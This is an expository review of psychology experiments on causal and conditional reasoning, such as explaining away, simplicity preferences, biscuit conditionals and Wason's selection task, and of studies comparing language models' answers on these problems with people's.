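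|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The larger leak has little effect on the last column, but it lowers the figure for "sprinkler off" from 0.78 to 0.49. If grass is often wet for unlisted reasons, ruling out the sprinkler is weaker evidence of rain. Someone who allows for such causes should therefore explain away less, so a small drop in an experiment need not be an error.

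Two other predictions don't depend on the leak. If nobody has looked at the grass, learning about the sprinkler doesn't change the probability of rain, which stays at 0.3. If the grass is known to be dry, the probability of rain is about 0.08 whether or not the sprinkler was on. These cases are a cleaner test of whether people treat the two causes as independent.

### How 48 students judged causes

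*Failures of explaining away and screening off* (Rehder and Waldmann, 2017) compared people who learned about causes from samples of data with people who only read a description. The 48 New York University undergraduates whose answers researchers now compare with those of language models only read a description. They learned about a collider through a cover story from meteorology, economics or sociology. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these stories, in which high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility because big cities offer opportunities, and low interest in religion also causes it because people without religious restraint accumulate wealth. The experimenters chose topics that students would know little about, and reversed the direction of the variables for some students, so that high urbanization caused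 *low* mobility.

After a test on this material, the students made eleven judgments on a slider from 0 to 100, with a diagram of the collider still on the screen. Some judgments were about the effect given the causes, and others were about one cause given the other cause, the effect or both. The stories didn't specify priors, causal strengths or leak, so no single number was correct, and a student's reasoning can be judged only by the pattern of answers.

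The students judged the effect more likely when more causes were present. They explained away only a little: when the effect was present, they rated a cause about 10 points lower if the other cause was present than if it was absent. When they knew nothing about the effect, they rated a cause as more likely if the other was present, though the instructions described the causes as independent. This is called a Markov violation because it breaks the Markov condition, a rule about independence in the networks that researchers use to model causes.

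Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, describe Markov violations and failures of explaining away as two ways in which people seem to fall short of optimal reasoning. Rehder and Waldmann attribute both to an associative bias that they call the rich-get-richer principle. People who know that three things are connected tend to expect them together, so the presence of any one makes the others seem more likely. They therefore rate a cause as more likely when the other cause is present, which produces the Markov violation and also works against explaining away. An advantage of this account is that it covers both results with one idea. Psychologists have also found Markov violations in many causal structures besides colliders.

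The competing view is that the students made sensible assumptions, such as a large leak, about stories that left a lot out. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, fitted the noisy-OR to the students' answers and concluded that people, unlike most of the language models they tested, allow for causes the story doesn't mention. But the leak would have to be very large to account for the weak explaining away by itself. With the priors and strengths of the lawn example, explaining away shrinks to 10 points only at a leak of about 0.55, which means that the grass is wet on more than half of the nights with neither rain nor sprinkler. If the causes were weaker, a smaller leak would be enough. The fitted leak is also not independent evidence, since it comes partly from the same weak explaining away it is meant to explain.

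Cruz and colleagues suggest that people may assume the causes interact. Their example is an island where several types of mosquito carry the same fever. If the germs from different bites reinforce each other, two bites are more likely to cause the fever than the noisy-OR model predicts, and someone who has the fever and one known bite should be less quick to rule out a second. They also propose that people don't adjust a judgment when the correct change is too small to matter to them.

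The Markov violation would be justified only if the students thought that the causes themselves tend to occur together. A leak or an interaction can't justify it, because both concern how the causes produce the effect, and in these questions the students knew nothing about the effect. The students could plausibly have thought that cities and low interest in religion occur together. But then those who read a reversed version should have answered differently, and Rehder and Waldmann found no significant difference. The Markov violation is therefore better evidence of a bias than the weak explaining away is.

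The slider may also have contributed, because it started at 50 and could have drawn answers towards the middle. That would shrink differences between ratings, including the drop that measures explaining away, but it wouldn't create a difference between ratings that should be equal.

A third possibility is that people start the right calculation but stop too early. Rehder (2024), in *Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, tests a model called the mutation sampler, in which a reasoner imagines a limited number of concrete situations and counts how often each cause occurs in them. The reasoner starts from situations where everything is present or everything is absent and changes one thing at a time. With few samples, those starting points are overrepresented, so the causes seem to occur together. If this is right, the errors should shrink as people take more time to think,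 which we would not expect if they came from a fixed associative habit.

### One disease or two

In a collider problem, people judge each cause separately and may end up believing in both. In other experiments, they choose the best explanation. In 1993 the psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall described a woman called Cheryl, who has felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. She could be pregnant, or three things could be true together: she has mononucleosis, she has stopped exercising and she has caught a virus. Pregnancy explains all three symptoms, so it has greater breadth than any one of the other causes, and it is simpler than the three together. People rated pregnancy above the three-part explanation, whether they were asked how good each explanation was or how probable.

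Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that Read and Marcus-Newhall's participants may have cared only about probability. Three separate misfortunes are usually less likely than one. When Lombrozo multiplied the probabilities that the participants had given for the three parts of the more complex explanation, the product was always lower than the probability for the simple explanation.

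Lombrozo invented diseases for aliens on the planet Zorg to separate a preference for simple explanations from a preference for probable ones. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% found Tritchet's syndrome the most satisfying explanation. Many of them justified this by saying that one disease is more likely than two, so this result, like the one about Cheryl, may reflect judgments of probability rather than a preference for simplicity itself.

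In the next experiment, 144 students also read how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. Each student saw one set of numbers. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 aliens, while the other two diseases ranged from rare to very common. At their most common (610 and 620 aliens), having both was ten times as likely as having Tritchet's syndrome. In a third experiment, 108 students had to learn the frequencies by watching screens of aliens that had tested positive or negative, without being given totals. The table shows the percentage of students who chose the single disease at the four odds used in both experiments, next to the probability those odds imply.

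| Odds of one disease against two | Implied probability of the single disease | Chose it after reading numbers | Chose it after watching aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The students responded to the frequencies, but a majority still preferred the one-disease explanation when having two diseases was twice as likely. Lombrozo calculated that the group that read numbers behaved as if the simpler explanation started with odds of about four to one in its favour, and then adjusted for the frequencies about as much as it should have. Each student made only one choice, so this may not describe any individual student. A mixture of people who always pick the simplest explanation and people who always pick the most likely one could produce similar percentages.

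In the group that read numbers, the cause doesn't seem to be that students didn't know how to multiply probabilities. More than two-thirds of them solved a separate problem that required it, and those who solved it were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose the two diseases.

The students in the third experiment also estimated how common each disease was. Only about 7% of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the odds were 1 to 2 against it, students who had chosen it gave an average estimate of 19%, compared with 8% among those who had chosen two diseases. At odds of 1 to 10, the averages were 29% and 10%. Lombrozo argues that committing to the simple explanation distorted the estimates, because students who chose it when it was likely did not inflate them. If so, choosing an explanation can change how a person later remembers the evidence for it.

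A fourth experiment used odds of 2 to 3 and told one group how many aliens had each *pair* of diseases, so they didn't have to multiply anything. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% of people who saw the same odds without this help. Asking a different group for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a smaller effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity mostly when the probabilities are hard to work out.

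### When people prefer more causes

Lombrozo's diseases always produced their symptoms, so one disease and two explained them equally well. Real explanations often differ in how well they fit. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, give the example of an aeroplane crash. Either the landing system failed, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or both the wings and the engine did, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 if the two failures are independent. If either explanation would make a crash certain, the landing system is the better explanation by 1,000 to 1. Now suppose that black smoke came from the engine before the crash, and that smoke and a crash together would be certain with the double failure but have a probability of only 1 in 10,000 if the landing system failed. The odds become

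$$1000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10},$$

so the more complex explanation is now ten times as likely.

Johnson and colleagues propose that people handle this trade-off with two opposing rules of thumb, treating simple explanations as more probable in advance and complex ones as a better fit to the evidence. To test this, they told people that one disease "can cause" two symptoms and that two other diseases can cause one each. On a scale from −5 to 5, people leaned 2.2 points towards the single disease when asked which kind of patient was more common, but 1.4 points towards the two diseases when asked which patient was more likely to develop both symptoms. In another study, the preference for a single disease fell from 3.8 points when diseases always caused their symptoms to 2.5 when they did so 80% of the time, even though the experimenters had set the numbers so that both explanations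 still fitted equally well.

The second rule may depend on wording. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, found the opposite. People rated the symptoms as more probable given one disease than given two. They then reproduced both results and traced part of the difference to whether the scenario suggests that a single disease's symptoms occur together or independently. When symptoms occur together, one disease does fit the pair better, so people who gave either answer may have been reasoning well.

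People's preference for simple explanations also depends on the causal structure. In an experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found the strongest preference when one or two causes had to account for two separate effects, as on Zorg. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed in a third structure. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* reports that people judge simplicity by counting the causes that are themselves unexplained, so adding an intermediate step to an explanation doesn't make it less simple by this measure.

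Outside the laboratory, people often like more detailed explanations. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such findings. One team collected explanations from Wikipedia and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, and found that readers gave higher ratings to explanations with more causal mechanisms. Other researchers found that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains, or that they like detail even when it has no causal relevance. These studies are hard to compare with Lombrozo's, because a longer answer on Reddit may add true steps to the same account, whereas a second disease is a further assumption that could be false.

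### Effects that nobody has checked

An explanation may also predict things that nobody has looked for, which psychologists call its latent scope. Suppose two equally common diseases always cause a fever, and one of them also always changes the patient's blood in a way no doctor has tested for. Because both diseases always cause a fever, a patient's fever doesn't favour one diagnosis over the other. People still tend to prefer the disease that causes only a fever.

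Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, describe an everyday version in which Lois paints her nails in the shower, either because she is afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug or because she is obsessive-compulsive. The disorder would lead us to expect many other odd habits that nobody has mentioned, and people tended to favour the rug explanation. This example alone can't establish a bias, since the disorder is uncommon and worry about a rug may be more probable. The case of the equally common diseases avoids that problem, but even there the preference would be reasonable if people assumed the blood was normal because nobody mentioned it. The preference is a mistake only if they understand that nobody has checked the blood.

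The effect matters for abduction because unchecked predictions make a hypothesis testable. A doctor who distrusts a diagnosis because it predicts a blood result that nobody has checked could order the blood test instead.

### Are explanatory virtues just probabilities?

Philosophers call features such as simplicity and breadth explanatory virtues, and disagree about whether they are anything over and above probability. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that they are parts of a single Bayesian calculation. For a hypothesis $H$ and facts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, written together as $x$, they start from the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which can take the form

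$$\log P(H \mid x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid H) + \log \frac{P(x \mid H)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid H)} + \log P(H) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term, descriptiveness, measures how well the hypothesis predicts each fact separately. The second, co-explanation, measures how well it predicts that the facts occur together. For example, one disease might produce each of two symptoms half the time, but always both or neither, so the probability of the pair is 0.5. Another might produce each symptom 60% of the time, independently, so the probability of the pair is only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The second disease scores higher on descriptiveness, but the first scores higher overall because of co-explanation.

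Simplicity belongs in the prior, $P(H)$, which penalizes elaborate hypotheses by the same amount whatever the data. Lombrozo's results with written numbers roughly fit this pattern. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also use their scheme to describe bad reasoning, such as that of a conspiracy theorist who may value co-explanation so highly that they accept many hidden connections in order to tie every fact to every other.

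A Bayesian scheme like this can fit almost any preference if researchers choose the prior afterwards, so a real test has to measure people's priors. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo measured them in 233 American adults, using the alien diseases. People gave the single disease a higher prior than the pair (33% against 23%) and also thought it more likely to produce the symptoms (81% against 66%). In a Bayesian calculation, these two judgments determine how the explanations compare in probability. Yet after Vrantsidis and Lombrozo controlled for both statistically, people still rated the single disease about 27 points higher on a 100-point scale, whether they were judging its probability or how satisfying it was.

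In a second study, they gave 233 other people the priors and likelihoods, using the earlier participants' figures. The unexplained advantage of the single disease fell to 13 points for probability but stayed at 24 for satisfaction. The drop for probability fits Lombrozo's earlier finding that people use simplicity as a substitute for a hard calculation. The satisfaction ratings are harder to explain with the Bayesian account. People may enjoy simple explanations, or find them easier to remember and use.

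Other evidence suggests that people aren't looking for the most probable explanation. In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) told people that disease A causes fever in aliens by itself, while disease B causes it only together with C or D. They gave the frequency of each disease and asked for the single best explanation of one alien's fever. B with C was less probable and more complex than A, but it was the most common answer, at 43% to A's 40%. A formal model that ranks explanations by their probability given the evidence had almost no correlation with how often people offered them (−0.06).

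Two other models matched people's answers better. One measures how much better a hypothesis predicts the observation than its rivals do. The other measures how much the effect would change if someone brought about the proposed causes. Their correlations with people's answers were only about 0.2 for the fever, but reached 0.83 and 0.93 in a scenario about vaccination and genetic risk. When 165 other people rated explanations that the experimenters had written, these two models again did better, but by a narrower margin. The probability model was at some disadvantage because it had to specify whether every disease was present or absent, and people rarely explain a fever by listing the diseases a patient doesn't have.

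Explanations can also change what people consider probable. Lombrozo cites a 1983 study in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked how likely the United States was to break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. People gave a higher probability when asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The longer story can't be more probable than the break alone, since it is only one way the break could happen. No choice of priors makes that judgment consistent with probability theory, so the Bayesian account can at most describe how people ought to weigh such a story.

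## People and models given the same conditional problems

Researchers can give people and models the same problems and check whether their answers agree, without first deciding which answers are right. This helps with conditionals, because logicians and ordinary speakers often disagree about them. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 language models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

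### Promises and pizza

The problems used two kinds of conditional that have the same form. "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" is a promise, and listeners usually take "if" to mean "if and only if". In "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Linguists call this second kind a biscuit conditional, after the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of telling someone that there are biscuits on the sideboard if they want them.

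In the critical problems, the antecedent was false. Participants read that the lawn had not been mown and the flowers needed watering, then what Mary had promised, and then the question "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got €50?" Morosi and colleagues expected "no" for promises and "yes" for biscuit conditionals. Each person answered three critical problems of each kind, and each model answered nine of each kind in every language, 36 in all, in October and November 2025. The table shows how often people and three of the models gave the expected answer.

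| | Promise (expected "no") | Biscuit conditional (expected "yes") |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

The human figures are close to the 82% and 58% that the psychologists Evcen and Barner found among English speakers. Most of the models, by contrast, applied a single reading to both kinds of sentence. Eight, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, read both as "if and only if", so they did well on promises and badly on biscuit conditionals. Another twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table of classical logic, in which "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. They seldom gave the expected answer to either kind. Of the remaining five, three were inconsistent, Falcon 7B tended to answer "yes" to everything, and the small, old model DistilBERT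 never gave an expected answer.

The human averages do not hide the same rigidity, with each person sticking to one reading. People gave the expected answer to 88% of promises and 57% of biscuit conditionals. If we pair a promise with a biscuit conditional that the same person answered, both answers must therefore be the expected ones at least 45% of the time (88 + 57 − 100), and nobody can give both by reading the two sentences the same way. On average, the 25 models also did better on promises than on biscuit conditionals, by a margin that did not differ significantly from the human one, but this average is misleading because hardly any single model answered like a person.

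Average accuracy over all the problems was about 64% to 65% in each of the four languages. Models with public weights did no better or worse than proprietary ones, and models trained to reason step by step did no better than the others.

### What counted as accurate

These percentages, which Morosi and colleagues call accuracy, measure agreement with an expected reading. People departed from that reading on 43% of the biscuit conditionals. They also sometimes departed from the expected answer on control problems, in which the context stated that the antecedent was true and the consequent false. The wording may explain this, since someone who answers strictly "based on what Mary says" could reasonably say "yes" even there.

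The coding of the answers is a bigger problem. On the truth table, a conditional with a false antecedent is true whether or not Paul got the money, so the logician's answer is "can't tell". The researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but sorted the models' answers into only true and false. Taken literally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores would mean that it nearly always said that Paul got the money without mowing the lawn, and that there was no pizza. It seems more likely that it wrote that one couldn't tell from Mary's words, and that the coders marked this as wrong.

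If so, many of the strongest models gave an answer that is correct in classical logic to a question that can be read as asking what strictly follows. They still differed from people, who mostly answered as they would in conversation. But the result doesn't show that these models can't work out what a speaker means by a promise. Asking "Did Paul probably get the money?" would test that more fairly.

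The truth table is itself a doubtful standard. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) point out in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that philosophers and linguists almost universally reject it as an account of "if" in ordinary language. If the truth table were correct, "No student will fail if she studies hard" would imply that every student will study hard. Holliday and his colleagues tested 29 models and compared the answers with what experts report about human judgments, but did not test people.

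Their models did not always follow the truth table. Under the truth table, "If the match is struck, it will light" implies that the match will light if someone soaks it in water and then strikes it. People reject this conclusion, and so did most of the models. Rejecting it amounts to treating the conditional as a rule with exceptions. Morosi and colleagues' "truth table" label therefore describes how twelve later models answered one kind of question, and may not describe how those models treat "if" in general.

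Holliday and colleagues also found mistakes that people reportedly don't make. Suppose that if the dog Fido isn't inside, he must be outside. We don't know where he is, so it isn't the case that he must be outside. Concluding that he is inside would be invalid, although the argument looks like modus tollens. Many models accepted arguments of this form. Some of them rejected the same argument when the second premise was that Fido "might not" be outside, even though they agreed that "might not" and "not must" are equivalent. On the simpler inferences whose validity nobody disputes, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5% without a chain of thought, where guessing would give 50%. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

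### Socks and televisions

People can also rate how acceptable a conditional sounds, instead of judging what follows from it. On Evans and Over's account, "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" should be acceptable, because the TV will very probably be working if we suppose he is wearing socks. Most people find the sentence odd, presumably because the socks have nothing to do with the TV.

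Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer measured this effect in 2016 with 144 conditionals in twelve everyday scenes. In one scene, Nicole, who has pale and sensitive skin, wants a tan. In "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned", the antecedent supports the consequent. In other versions, the antecedent counts against the consequent (if she sunbathes, she will stay pale) or is irrelevant to it (if she knows what a computer is, she will get sunburned). Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, gave the same scenes to two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, and compared the models' ratings with the published human ratings.

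On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average rating was 69 when the antecedent supported the consequent, 24 when it counted against the consequent and 25 when it was irrelevant. All four models also gave low ratings to the last two kinds of conditional. But without worked examples in the prompt, they rated supporting conditionals lower than people did, with Qwen 72B averaging 66 and the other three 51 to 56.

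Llama 70B's ratings rose steeply with the probability it had given the consequent, supposing the antecedent was true, and relevance made no clear difference beyond that. The simple probabilistic account predicts this pattern in people, so the model fits that theory of human reasoning better than people do. When the prompt included three worked examples, relevance did affect the model's ratings, but it combined with probability differently than it does in people. People's ratings rise most steeply with probability when the antecedent supports the consequent, whereas Llama 70B's rose most steeply when the antecedent counted against it.

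Larger models were not consistently closer to people. The human ratings are an imprecise benchmark, though, because some conditionals had only three human ratings, while others had ten. Each model rated every conditional five times, which makes its average look more precise than the human average, but it still represents only that model.

### Whether Sara has a wetsuit

Listeners also infer what the speaker of a conditional takes for granted, which linguists call a presupposition. If someone says "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up", we conclude that John has a sister, whether or not he flies. But if someone says "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", we may conclude only that John has a wetsuit if he is a diver. Linguists disagree about why listeners treat the two sentences differently.

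One explanation is that listeners consider how much the antecedent raises the probability of the presupposition. Being a diver makes owning a wetsuit much more likely, so the listener keeps the condition. Flying to London doesn't change the probability of having a sister, so the listener drops the condition and concludes that there is a sister. Azin, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) with 90 sentences whose antecedents were relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant to the presupposition. They asked 120 people and four models to rate from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposition was to be true. In half of the design, they added a line of background, such as the city the person came from.

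People gave an average of about 5.3 when the presupposition was likely and the antecedent relevant, and considerably less when the antecedent was irrelevant. The models' averages without the background line were:

| Model | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |

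The two small models, Qwen and Llama, came closest to people. With the background line, their ratings had weak rank correlations with the human averages, 0.38 for Qwen and 0.30 for Llama. Gemini's correlation was 0.26 with that line and not significant without it. GPT-5's was not significant either way.

Azin and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4 check the written reasoning of all four models against a list of yes-or-no questions based on linguistic theory. On this check, the models' order reversed. With the background line, GPT-5 met 63% of the criteria and Gemini 61%, while Llama and Qwen met about 40%. Two linguistics students who rechecked a sample agreed with Claude's verdicts 79% of the time. Azin and colleagues suggest that the small models produce humanlike ratings from superficial word associations. They add that the larger models may simply be better at writing explanations, or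 that the checklist may not describe what people do.

That last possibility deserves more weight than they give it. They criticise GPT-5 for giving Sara's wetsuit the same rating, 6, as Jack the diver's, when the sentence about Sara was "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". But liking coffee has no bearing on wetsuits, so on the explanation above a listener should conclude that Sara has one. As we would then expect, GPT-5 and Gemini both gave their highest average ratings to sentences with irrelevant antecedents, while people did the opposite. Perhaps people found the sentence about coffee so strange that they stopped trusting the speaker and relied on how common wetsuits are. In that case, the experiment is good evidence that these models differ from people, but it does little to show that they understand conditionals less well.

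### Four cards, in 2022 and 2026

Wason's selection task has been used with models for longer. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether familiar or believable content helps models as it helps people. They wrote new versions of the selection task and two other tasks, and gave them to people and to models up to the generation of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

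On the easiest task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models were mostly right whatever the content. With syllogisms, both accepted arguments more readily when the conclusion was believable, much as Evans and colleagues had found in 1983. Among syllogisms of the same type, the same ones tended to be harder for both people and models. The models were also less confident on the syllogisms that took people longer to answer.

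Models matched people less closely on the selection task. People did no better than chance overall, and only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules. The models generally did better than people and gained at least as much from a realistic rule. When they erred, people tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned, while models more often chose a card on which the antecedent was false. Both people and models had to choose exactly two cards, so people could not give the common answer of turning over just one.

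Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested nine newer models on this task. Half of their 160 problems had deontic rules, such as a rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. The other half had arbitrary rules about symbols, numbers and letters. To solve a problem, a model had to choose all the right cards and no others. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of six models solved without worked examples.

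| Model | Deontic rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning model) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 99% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |

All nine models did better on deontic rules than on arbitrary ones, with every type of prompt. Abe and colleagues tested no people, but people usually succeed on arbitrary rules about one time in ten. Even the smallest Gemma model beat that rate, and the two reasoning models in the table were far above it. The newer models thus do better on deontic rules, as people do, but fail less often than people on arbitrary ones.

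Abe and colleagues also used negation to distinguish between two explanations of the usual mistake. People might look for cards that would confirm the rule, or they might choose whatever cards the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. If the rule is that the visitor must enter the room when the lamp is on, the card to check shows a visitor who stays out, which the rule doesn't mention. If the rule is instead that the visitor must *not* enter, the card to check shows a visitor who enters, so someone who merely matches words will choose correctly. The small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b chose the needed card in 55% of problems of the first form and 95% of the second. Matching would produce this pattern, and most of the other models leaned the same way on deontic rules.

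The reasoning models' errors on arbitrary rules did not fit this pattern, and many may not be errors. In one problem, the rule is that a card with a multiple of 3 on one side has a musical instrument on the other, and the cards show 9, 11, a violin and a bicycle. In the answer key, the cards to turn over are the 9 and the bicycle. But the basic prompt omits the fact that each card has a number on one side and a picture on the other. Wason's instructions included the equivalent fact for letters and numbers. Without it, the 11 could have a 9 on its back, which would break the rule, so a careful reader should turn it over too.

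The largest reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, chose the extra card in 8 of the 20 problems of this form. It never did so when the rule was that the other side does *not* show the item in question, in which case a second number on the back could not break the rule. This looks more like a strict reading of an incomplete instruction than a human bias. Part of the gap between deontic and arbitrary rules may have the same cause, since nobody expects a card about one nurse to have a second nurse on the back.

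### Sharing people's fallacies

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people on all 64 types of syllogism, looking for human fallacies. They used unrelated occupations and activities as terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that prior beliefs couldn't guide the answers.

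On the 27 types of syllogism with a valid conclusion, people were right about half of the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The types that the models often got wrong were also hard for people. For example, if no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, then some chemists are not artists. People gave that conclusion in only 3% of their answers, and most said that no artists are chemists. The models made the same mistake, and the larger ones were somewhat more prone to such confident mistakes than the smaller ones.

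The other 37 types have no valid conclusion. People are reluctant to answer "nothing follows", but the models almost never did, so the models' accuracy on these types was close to zero. The prompt was partly responsible, because Eisape and colleagues got that answer more often when they questioned the models differently. The models of late 2025 behaved very differently, if they really did answer Morosi and colleagues that Mary's promise left the matter open.

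Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, asked what share of a model's errors are the kind people make. They took their predictions from the erotetic theory of reasoning, according to which people treat premises as raising a question and then drop possible answers too early. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. We then learn that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because the second alternative could still be the true one, but about 60% of people say that it does. According to the theory, Sally's king seems to answer the question in favour of the first alternative, so people drop the second.

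A program based on the theory generated 383 problems for which the predicted human answer is a fallacy. Richardson and colleagues set the problems in twelve scenarios, including an alchemist's laboratory, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

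The share of errors that matched the predicted fallacies rose with a model's rating, though the rank correlation was moderate (0.36). The share of correct answers, which averaged 41% and ranged from 19% to 92%, did not rise with rating. This is surprising for models that differ so much in other respects, but the scoring may help explain it. Any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct, so a model could pass by repeating a premise, while a more informative answer risked being wrong.

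Reversing the order of the premises doesn't change what logically follows from them, but it often prevents the fallacy in people. It also helped most of the models. Depending on the model, between 20% and 88% of the fallacious answers became correct.

A theory predicts these human fallacies, but Richardson and colleagues did not test people on the 383 problems. As with affirming the consequent, the fallacious answer can be a sensible guess, because Sally's king is some evidence for the first alternative, which requires another player to have a king. A stronger model that makes more of these mistakes might simply be drawing defeasible conclusions.

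### Problems that models may have read before

Psychologists have been publishing Wason's task, with its solution and the usual mistakes, since the 1960s, and the text used to train language models very probably includes many of those discussions. A model may therefore give the correct answer, or make a typical human error, because its training text described it. This can make the model look more logical or more human than it is, and we can't tell from a score alone which has happened.

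Some studies are more exposed than others to the risk that models saw their problems in training. The promise about mowing the lawn is Geis and Zwicky's 1971 example with a different sum of money, and the conditionals about sunburn and televisions have been in print since 2016. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems to avoid this, and Richardson and colleagues generated theirs with a program. New wording prevents a model from recalling a particular problem, but the form is still recognizable. A model that has learned to check "p and not q" in the selection task can apply this to nurses and gloves as easily as to vowels and even numbers.

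Holliday and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that familiarity matters. Models did well on basic forms such as modus ponens and made their strangest mistakes on arguments that only a few specialist papers discuss, though those arguments may also be harder. In another test, asking whether a "form of argument" was "logically valid" made some models accept fewer fallacies, but some also accepted fewer valid inferences. Holliday and colleagues suspect that this wording leads models to draw on texts about formal logic.

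For this reason, a mismatch with people can be more informative than a match. Discussions of biscuit conditionals are also in print, but training on them did not lead GPT-5 or Llama 3.3 to answer as people do. Researchers still need to check that people and models understood the question in the same way, and the missing instruction about the backs of the cards shows how easily they can understand it differently. A match would be more informative if people's answers were unknown when the model was trained and differed from what the published theories predict. The wetsuit experiment comes close to meeting both conditions, and the best agreement between a model and people in it was a correlation of 0.38.

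None of these studies repeats Byrne's suppression task. The Belief-R and RULEBREAKERS tests come closer, but they score models against an answer key.

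## People and models given the same causal problems

On causal problems, most recent models explain away more than people do and are less likely to treat independent causes as connected. The evidence comes mainly from three studies that gave models questions about two causes of one effect, which 48 students had already answered for Rehder and Waldmann.

### Four models and two sets of results

In 2025, Dettki and colleagues began by testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The students had learned their story in advance, but each prompt to the models contained the whole story and one question. The models had to answer with only a number from 0 to 100.

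All four models rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. Few of GPT-3.5's other ratings made sense. When nothing was known about the effect, it rated a cause as more likely if the other cause was present, and by a wider margin than the students did. The other three models rated a cause at about 50 whether the other cause was present or absent. This is the right pattern for independent causes, but 50 is also a natural answer for a model that has no information about the cause.

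Explaining away was harder for the models. In the lawn example, rain is less likely if the sprinkler was on and more likely if it was off. None of the four models fully reproduced both changes. Gemini rated a cause less likely when the other was present, but raised its rating by less than 2 points when the other was absent. Claude raised its rating a lot when the other cause was absent, but also raised it when the other cause was present.

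Claude's ratings are inconsistent whatever we assume about the story. The probability of one cause, before we know about the other, has to be a weighted average of its probabilities in the two possible cases:

$$P(C_1 \mid E) = P(C_2 \mid E)\,P(C_1 \mid E, C_2) + P(\neg C_2 \mid E)\,P(C_1 \mid E, \neg C_2)$$

If the probability rises in both cases, any average of the two must be higher than the starting probability. These ratings are averages over several versions of the stories, so Claude may have been less inconsistent within a single version. The students' average ratings were at least in the right order.

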